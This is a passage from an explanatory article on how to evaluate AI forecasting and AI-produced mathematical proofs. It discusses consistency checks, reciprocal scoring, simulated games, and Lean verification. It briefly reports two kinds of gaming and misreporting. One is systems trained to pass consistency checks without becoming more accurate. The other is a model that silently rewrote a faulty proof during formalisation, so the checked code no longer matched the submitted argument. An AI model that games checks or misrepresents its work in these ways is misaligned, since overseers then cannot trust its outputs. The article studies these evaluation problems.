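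Potash could calculate the correct answers because the items were invented. For every model, larger contradictions came with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Looking within each model avoids the problem of comparing strong models with weak ones, and the result suggests that a user can treat a contradiction as a warning about a particular answer. Some of the correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. The test used only about 90 items, none of them about real future events.

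### Repairing a contradiction

A developer can make a system pass consistency checks by adjusting its answers. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaces its answers with the prices the imaginary trader would move them to. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks they used to adjust its answers, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 in 2023 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

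Yuan and colleagues use an election to illustrate the difficulty. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts contradict each other because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast worse, since it was already correct.

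Even so, the repaired pair has a better total Brier score than the original pair in every possible outcome.

| Outcome | Total for 40% and 50% | Total for 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by 1% to 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Anything else | 0.410 | 0.405 |

This is an instance of a general theorem. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that if a set of forecasts breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them scores better whatever happens. No set that obeys them can be beaten this way. The theorem holds for every continuous proper scoring rule, including the Brier and logarithmic scores.

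But it guarantees only that some coherent set is better, and a careless repair can produce a coherent set that scores worse. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, it removed every contradiction but made the Brier score on the original questions 4% worse. A model they trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast removed 82 to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so much of that gain did not require coherence.

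Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a small model trained on the outcomes of past questions had 15% smaller violations by the betting measure, although it got worse at negation. Developers can also train directly for consistency, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several such attempts, including rewards for consistent forecasts. Passing a check is then weaker evidence about the rest of a system's forecasts, because the system may have learned only to pass that check.

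### A forecaster who is coherent and badly wrong

Suppose a forecaster invents a detailed history of the next ten years, then gives 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. The answers can't contradict one another because they all describe the same history. If the history is mostly wrong, the forecaster's Brier score will be close to 1, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

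Such certainty would be easy to notice, but the bad forecaster can hide it by mixing in a good forecaster's view. Suppose the good forecaster gives a 10% chance to a recession next year, 20% to the government falling and 5% to both. In the invented history, both happen. The bad forecaster gives that history a weight of 90% and the good forecaster's view 10%, and calculates every answer from the mixture.

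| Question | Good forecaster | Coherent but wrong forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | 10% | 91% |
| No recession | 90% | 9% |
| Government falls | 20% | 92% |
| Both | 5% | 90.5% |
| At least one | 25% | 92.5% |
| Government falls, given a recession | 50% | 99.5% |

Both columns obey every rule derived above, apart from rounding. If neither event happens, the good forecaster's Brier score on the two events is 0.025 and the bad forecaster's is 0.84. A third forecaster, who gives 10% to a recession and 80% to no recession, fails the negation check. Yet if there is no recession, this forecaster scores 0.025 on those two questions, compared with 0.83 for the bad forecaster, whose answers are coherent.

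If the rule behind a check is sound, a failure proves that at least one answer is wrong and that a better set of answers exists. It doesn't identify which answer is wrong. Testers repeat the questions because one failure can't show whether the system is generally unreliable or merely gave a stray answer. A failure also doesn't show that people would have done better, since human probability judgments are famously incoherent too, as Potash notes.

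A pass shows only that the system avoided the contradictions the tester looked for. It is stronger evidence if the system answered each question separately, its developers had not trained it on the check, and a system that answered 50% to everything would have failed. The forecaster with the invented history could still pass under all these conditions, and testers could detect it only by comparing its forecasts with what happened.

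## Questions that resolve late or never

Nobody can check a forecast about 2036 until 2036, when the system that made it will be long out of use. Epoch AI (2026) found that the leading model on its index of AI capabilities held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. In 2036 a tester would learn how good a 2026 system had been, but that would be of little help to anyone choosing a system then.

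Waiting doesn't help with every question, as the examples in this table show.

| Kind of question | Example | When someone can score the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Will a pandemic kill more than ten million people before 2050? | By 2050 |
| Conditional | If the United States doubles its funding for the World Health Organization in 2027, will a pandemic kill more than a million people in 2028? | In 2029, but only if the United States doubles its funding |
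| Causal | Would doubling the funding make such a pandemic less likely? | Never directly, because history runs only once |
| Never fully resolvable | Will humans die out before 2100? | Only if they don't |

A forecast on a conditional question can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 5% chance of coming true, a tester needs 20 questions on average to get one score. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out that setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. Anyone alive to score the forecast will have seen the question resolve No, so a forecaster who always says 0% will have a perfect record, however large the risk was.

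### When a correct conditional forecast misleads

People usually ask conditional questions to learn what a policy would do. Conditional forecasts may not show the relative value of different policies, even if every forecast is correct. In FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, an interview about a contest on climate policy, Dempsey said, however, that they would make it "unmistakably clear".

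Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A mandate may reduce deaths, but a high death toll also makes a government more likely to impose one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and that masks reduce deaths by 10% in either case.

| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
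|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government mandates masks | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 180,000 |

If the government mandates masks, the epidemic is probably severe, and the expected number of deaths is 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000. If it doesn't, the epidemic is probably mild, and the expected number is 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes it look as if a mandate causes 84,000 deaths. A mandate imposed regardless of severity would reduce expected deaths from 300,000 to 270,000.

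Karger and colleagues would therefore ask forecasters to assume that the government imposes the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then don't have to consider why a government might act. But nobody can score their answers, because no government will impose the policy under those conditions.

Another approach is to add the missing facts to the conditions. In the example, comparing severe epidemics only with severe ones, and mild with mild, gives the right answer. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI could do this for many facts at once. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, though no studies have tested how well it works. The method works only if the forecaster has thought of every fact that affects both the policy and the outcome.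 Including too much can also give a wrong answer. For example, comparing only cases with the same number of infections after the mandate would hide any benefit that masks had by preventing infections.

AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the institute tested this about a year earlier. It found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. This account is second-hand and gives no figures. The people at the institute thought that current systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters, and the institute was working on a benchmark to measure the difference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi replied that it was confident in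 its conditional forecasts and was already supplying them to institutional customers. That is evidence of demand, but customers can't check most of these forecasts either.

### Judging a forecaster by nearer questions

When a question resolves too late to be useful for testing, the simplest substitute is to score systems on questions that resolve this year and assume that the more accurate systems will also be more accurate about 2050. Almost all the evidence on AI forecasting so far applies to the long term only if this assumption holds.

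*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, which they can't do many times with questions that take decades to resolve. They may also learn the wrong habits from succeeding on short-term questions. For example, assuming that things will change more slowly than you think works well for the next three months but may work badly for the next thirty years. An AI system trained on thousands of recently resolved questions could learn that habit thoroughly.

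A more careful version picks early events that bear on the distant question. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a method called conditional trees, in which experts identify such events. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 20% chance of happening by 2050, and an earlier event a 30% chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, the forecaster would raise the 20% to 40%, and otherwise lower it to about 11%. A tester can score the 30% in 2030, but can't score the 40% or the 11%, which measure how much the event matters, until 2050. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of ten questions from the study, has an end date in July 2100.

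Small disasters can also be used as a proxy for large ones. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are observable and may be evidence about the larger ones. The number of small earthquakes, for example, helps to predict how often large ones will occur, but nobody knows whether disasters caused by AI follow a similar pattern.

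### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Checking whether forecasting skill lasts requires old forecasts precise enough to score, and few were. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and the forecast didn't state how close would count as right. Sometimes the data needed to judge a forecast are private, untrustworthy or no longer collected.

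The best evidence on human forecasters comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he gave 34 forecasters a similar list and added 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The last questions resolved in 2022.

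Four forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were specialists on nuclear weapons, and nine were specialists on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. The Brier scores below are averages over the three time spans.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions where change occurred within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
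| Score from always forecasting the overall rate of change | about 0.08 | 0.128 |

Both groups did better than a forecast based only on how often change actually occurred, a rate no one could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly better than the generalists, and not because they predicted change more often. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of change, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew with each additional year about 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

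The result contradicts the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is always futile, but it depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The test that found the specialists' advantage used 126 combinations of country and time span, but the three forecasts for each country overlap. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer 0%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

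The study also illustrates how little a 25-year record may reveal about a longer period. In 1997 the forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better score so far, since no such attack has occurred. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which was more accurate up to 2022 doesn't help in choosing between their forecasts for 2097. The specialists' lead also depends on a single outcome. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have had the worse Brier score for the two shorter periods, 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the generalists.

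### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how closely their forecast matches the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

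Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could agree on 500 million after serious modelling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero after no work. Once they expect to agree on a number, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the low-effort answers by assuming that Anna always does the serious modelling, that the others know someone will, and that everyone who does it expects to reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling too.

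These assumptions encourage effort, but they don't remove a mistake that everyone makes. Let θ be the correct answer and c an error that both groups share, perhaps because they read the same misleading source. If a and b are the errors peculiar to each group, their forecasts are

A = θ + c + a and B = θ + c + b, so A − B = a − b.

The correct answer and any error the two groups share cancel out when one group's forecast is subtracted from the other's, so the groups can agree perfectly while both are badly wrong. Karger and colleagues justify their method with a mathematical model that avoids this problem by assuming that each forecaster's information is independent and centred on the truth.

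The assumption is much less plausible for AI systems that learned from largely the same text. Suppose two groups of them give an event a 5% chance when 20% would be right. Both groups get a perfect score because their forecasts match. A system that correctly estimates 20% and reports it loses 0.15² = 0.0225, so it would score better by reporting 5%. Karger and colleagues suggest large groups as one remedy when the forecasters are people, but an organiser can't rely on this for AI systems. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Fifty copies of one system using the same search engine may all miss it together.

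Karger and colleagues tested the method on people in June 2021. They asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about what COVID-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and the like would be at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to what happened, and another for prizes based on how close they were to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group was told that accuracy didn't matter. The researchers measured error in standard deviations relative to the control group's average.

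| Group | Median error of the central forecast | Median error over the full range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the central forecasts and slightly worse when the whole forecast range was scored (p = 0.03). The experiment is good evidence that people will put in effort when rewarded this way. It is weaker evidence about questions that never resolve, because the superforecasters, apparently the same people as the panel, were competing to predict real outcomes. The participants' target was therefore already tied to real outcomes less than four weeks ahead.

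In a second study in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19 that year. The teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83, although the teams never communicated. The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000.

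Nobody can score those estimates, but the forecasters also predicted the number of deaths without any new policy. Their median for 2020 was 280,000. The United States recorded just under 379,000, which was still within the range they considered plausible. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. So the forecasters who agreed closely about the policies had typically predicted far too few deaths. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

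### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a different reward in 2004, called Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score for choosing an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. A separate part rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of people think a city will be abandoned by 2100, while people predict on average that only 25% will think so. Answering Yes earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and answering No earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Yes wins although most people said No, because it was more common than people expected.

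This encourages honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the city will be abandoned has probably seen a reason to think so and will expect others to have seen it too. People who haven't seen it will expect fewer Yes answers. Believers therefore expect Yes to be more common than the average prediction, so they do best by answering Yes. The proof assumes a large group of people who reason this way from the same starting beliefs.

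Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Frank and colleagues (2017) in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. The method is meant only to elicit honest answers, which can still be wrong. If 80% of a group of AI systems have learned the same false figure, but on average they predict that only 60% will give it, the false answer scores 0.29 and the correct one −0.69. If the systems are so alike that each predicts the others' answers perfectly, the actual and predicted shares are equal, and every answer, true or false, scores ln 1 = 0.

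Using systems from different developers would reduce these problems for both methods, but only to the extent that the systems' errors differ. A tester can check whether the systems tend to be wrong about the same resolved questions. Whether they also share errors about 2050 again depends on how far skill on near questions carries over to distant ones.

### Models that know only the past

A model trained only on text from before 1931 could forecast events up to 1955, and a tester could score its 25-year forecasts the same day. Astral Codex Ten describes removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI as the "dream experimental setup" for testing long-term forecasts. An ordinary backtest can't do this with today's models because their training data covers the whole twentieth century.

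Models of this kind already exist. When a user asked one called Talkie-1930 whether India would ever be free, it answered that India would certainly never be free from British rule, but India became independent in 1947. One answer can't establish how well a model forecasts, and this one may repeat what many British writers of the time assumed. A proper test would need hundreds of questions, worded so that they don't give away the answers, and a probability from the model for each.

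The training text must also be free of later information. A scanned copy of a book from 1920 may contain an introduction from 1970, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. Far less text survives from before 1931 than developers use to train a leading model today. If the old model forecasts badly, it could be because the distant future is hard to predict or because the model is weak. Comparing its forecasts for one year ahead with those for 25 years ahead would help to distinguish these explanations, since a weak model should do badly on both.

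### Worlds that can be rerun

In a computer game, a tester can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute has built a test this way using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) describes the design and initial results.

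The forecaster receives a report of about 300 lines, with maps, describing a game after 60 turns. It then answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The program has already played the rest of the game, so it can score the answers immediately. The main test had 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 games. Nine selected models had average Brier scores from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made almost no mistakes on questions about the report itself, so poor reading doesn't explain their errors.

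The models did much worse on distant events. The average score of the nine models worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead, then improved slightly to 0.264 at 210 turns. On the distant questions, the models would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Lee and colleagues also cite an analysis of forecasts about how much money civilisations would have. A model's forecast included a low figure that the true amount should fall below only 10% of the time. On the most distant questions, the true amount fell below that figure about half the time.

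For causal questions, the program copies a saved game, makes one change and plays on. The two changes so far are switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. In one check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the questions were worded conditionally but nothing in the game had changed. The score worsened to 0.360 when the government did become a republic, so the wording alone didn't cause the difference. Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations, and two changes are too few to measure how well AI systems predict the effects of policies in general.

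The copied games also test only part of the problem. In the mask example, the difficulty was that governments choose mandates for a reason. In the copied games, the forecaster knows that the program made the change, and so doesn't have to consider why it happened. To test whether a system can tell the two situations apart, the institute would need to compare its forecasts for the altered copies with its forecasts for a large collection of ordinary games in which some civilisations became republics on their own, perhaps because they were already doing well. Lee and colleagues describe this part but have not yet released it.

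Games, unlike real events, can be rerun, so another plan is to continue each game many times from the same position with different random events. If a civilisation survives in 70 of 100 continuations, the right forecast is close to 70%, and a tester can score a single probability against that figure instead of against one Yes or No.

Results from the game may not apply to the real world. Freeciv's rules are fixed and simple programs control its civilisations, while real governments change their plans when they learn what others expect. Models that did well in the game also tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but the correlation was moderate (0.43 across 30 models). The only human results come from ten people who answered 24 questions, and their combined forecast was about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Astral Codex Ten suggests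 that the game could still be used to measure how much worse a system does on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones, even if the real world is harder to forecast. Conditional questions about real events could test for the same drop in accuracy, but only when the condition comes true.

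## Checking solutions to unsolved mathematical problems

Unlike a forecast, a proof can be checked as soon as it appears. A solution to an open problem shows that an AI system has gone beyond human mathematicians if the proof is correct, nobody had found one before, and the system did not depend on decisive human help. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic announced solutions to some of the most famous open problems. The evidence that these proofs are correct is mostly better than the evidence about how the systems found them.

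### What Lean checks

Many of these announcements came with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a person or an AI first needs a definition of "even", which is that a number equals 2k for some whole number k. They then state that if a and b are even, a + b is even. To prove this, they must give a whole number whose double is a + b. If a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m), so that number is k + m.

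Lean accepts even that last equation only if a rule justifies it, and someone must already have proved that rule from the definitions of addition and multiplication. If the author had given k × m instead of k + m, Lean would have rejected the proof.

A small core program, the kernel, does the final check and either accepts or rejects the whole proof. In discussing ten results that OpenAI published in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof once a kernel has accepted it. The model may have produced thousands of flawed arguments along the way, but the kernel would reject them all.

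### What Lean leaves to people

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that someone still has to check that this statement accurately expresses the original problem.

A small mistake in formalizing a hard problem can turn it into an easy one. The twin prime conjecture, which this example assumes is still open, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write it in Lean as the statement that for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with p − q no greater than 2. This version doesn't require p to be the larger prime. If p is 101 and q is 10,007, then p − q is −9,906, which is less than 2. Any two different primes larger than N work if p is the smaller one, so the statement follows from the ancient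 result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would rightly accept a proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't help solve the twin prime conjecture.

The risk is greater when the original question is vague. The Lean community (2026) discussed a Google DeepMind paper on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many are open-ended or easy to misread, and the paper concludes that an expert must still decide whether a formal proof answers the question Erdős meant.

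A proof may also rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. The word "sorry" in Lean code marks a step the author has skipped, and an author can also add an axiom, which Lean then treats as true. An author who added the twin prime conjecture as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, so a reader can catch this trick quickly. An impossible condition in the statement is harder to notice. A theorem about every fluid with a certain property is worthless if no fluid has that property, but Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

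The checking program could also contain a bug. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had produced the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced the next day that several different proof-checkers had accepted every step, and the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs.

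That is true of the steps, but the statement being proved has to be right too. The Riemann hypothesis is a fairly easy case, since it takes only a sentence or two to state, and a reader can skip most of the 17 million lines and check the final statement and the definitions it uses. Hindustan Times reported a few days later that nobody outside the team had yet said they had confirmed that the statement was right. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident that the proof was correct.

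### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official formulation has four versions. In versions A and B the flow always stays smooth, and in C and D it can break down.

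On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of versions C and D of the problem. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid from rest into a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. Version C allows an outside force, so the result answers the official problem but doesn't settle what happens without one. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a breakdown without any force. Part of their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

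OpenAI published both a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. The Lean proof doesn't verify the paper, though readers could easily assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

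Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper recovers a function from its rate of change in a certain direction. It bounds the first m derivatives of the recovered function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. The paper and the code also bound the effect of the fluid's pressure with different quantities, and neither bound can easily be derived from the other.

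None of this makes the Lean proof invalid. A weaker bound is good enough if all the later steps work with it, and Lean has checked that they do. But if the paper's stronger bound is wrong, the Lean check would not have revealed the error. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper contains a mistake. Hansen told the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*) that he thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

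They also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary prose is, in general, harder than problems already known to be unsolvable by any computer. This result concerns the worst case, so people can still compare a particular paper with its code, which is how the mismatches were found.

In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think any person had completely verified the proof. Mathematicians were still working through it at the end of October, and nobody appears to have announced a complete human check of the paper by December. The theorem therefore has strong support from Lean, but the written explanation has much less. The Clay Institute's procedure is slower still, because a solution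 must first appear in an approved academic outlet and then survive a waiting period, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### Lean compared with refereeing

A journal sends a paper to referees who specialize in the subject. They ask whether the main idea works, look closely at the steps that seem doubtful, and judge whether the result is new and worth publishing. They rarely verify every line. The proof assistant Lean does, but it doesn't check whether a theorem is new, whether it matters, or whether anybody can learn from the proof.

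OpenAI's largest release shows why both kinds of checking are useful. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Many, but not all, had Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that verification varied and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. A referee can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but Lean would have rejected the step. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three came from a group without Lean proofs.

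OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists faults in their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Together with the withdrawals, that makes 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This figure includes only errors found early, and we can't infer an error rate from it because specialists had not yet read most of the manuscripts.

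Reports differ on how much anyone outside OpenAI had checked the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. The second account better fits the group's task, which was to advise on how companies should publish such results. No independent check of the whole collection appears to have followed by December, so readers have to judge each result by its own Lean proof and any specialist comments on it.

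OpenAI also announced, on 26 October, that its model had solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use to describe subatomic forces. After checking that the statement in the Lean code matched the problem, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI declared itself satisfied on 10 November. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicists as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

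This division of work makes sense because the statement is short enough for people to read and discuss, while a computer can check the roughly one million lines of proof. The committee published the code, so others can repeat both checks even if they doubt a panel that OpenAI chose. But OpenAI had not released the written proof, so mathematicians could learn that the theorem was true without learning why. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

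### Whether anyone had solved it before

Lean would accept a proof that a model had copied from a textbook. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. But GPT-5 had only found ten papers that already contained solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the Erdős problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

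The papers were correct, and finding them was useful. A solution may be in an obscure journal, or its author may have used different terminology and never mentioned Erdős. But a successful search shows that a system is good at finding human work, whereas Weil had claimed that the system went beyond human work.

One safeguard is to search the literature before announcing a solution, which includes looking for the theorem under other names, checking whether it follows from a more general result, and asking specialists. AI systems can help, as GPT-5 did when it found papers that the list's maintainer had missed. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no earlier solution exists, but it is more convincing for a famous problem, where many specialists would have noticed a published solution, than for one of hundreds of minor questions on a website.

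Solutions also differ in how novel they are. In January 2026 OpenAI and Harmonic said their systems had solved an Erdős problem. TechSpot reports that some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work and questioned whether the approach was new. Mathematicians adapt known methods to new problems most of the time, but a system that does this gives weaker evidence of unusual ability than one that finds a new method.

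Even a thorough search covers only published work. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still examining it in late November. If it is correct, a human had also solved the problem, and only a few people knew about the proof.

Unpublished work can also reach an AI system. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had been using AI on related equations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The two teams had proved different results at that point, and OpenAI says that its proofs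 differ significantly from the pair's. It is therefore unlikely that the whole proof was copied, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check whether it contained a useful idea from the pair's work.

### Problems with unpublished answers

Testers can prevent a system from looking up a solution by using problems whose solutions nobody has published. Eleven prominent mathematicians did this in February 2026 with First Proof. They took ten research-level problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI systems a week to solve them (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*).

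OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts. Harvey's article credits the company with five solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems require complete arguments in specialised fields, which are hard to check without expert review. The organisers could at least compare each attempt with a solution they already had.

First Proof controls for copying much better than a list of open problems does, because a system can't retrieve a proof that exists only in its author's files, though it may still find a paper that contains most of the necessary ideas. However, a human had already solved every problem in First Proof. At least a couple had been open for years before that, so solving one in a week is impressive, but it only matches what people have achieved. Solving an open problem would exceed that, if the tester can establish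 that the problem really was open.

### How much the people contributed

OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes effort doesn't mention anyone supplying a mathematical idea, but its staff made several decisions that may have mattered:

- They chose the problem after the rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen, which suggested that such problems might now be within reach.
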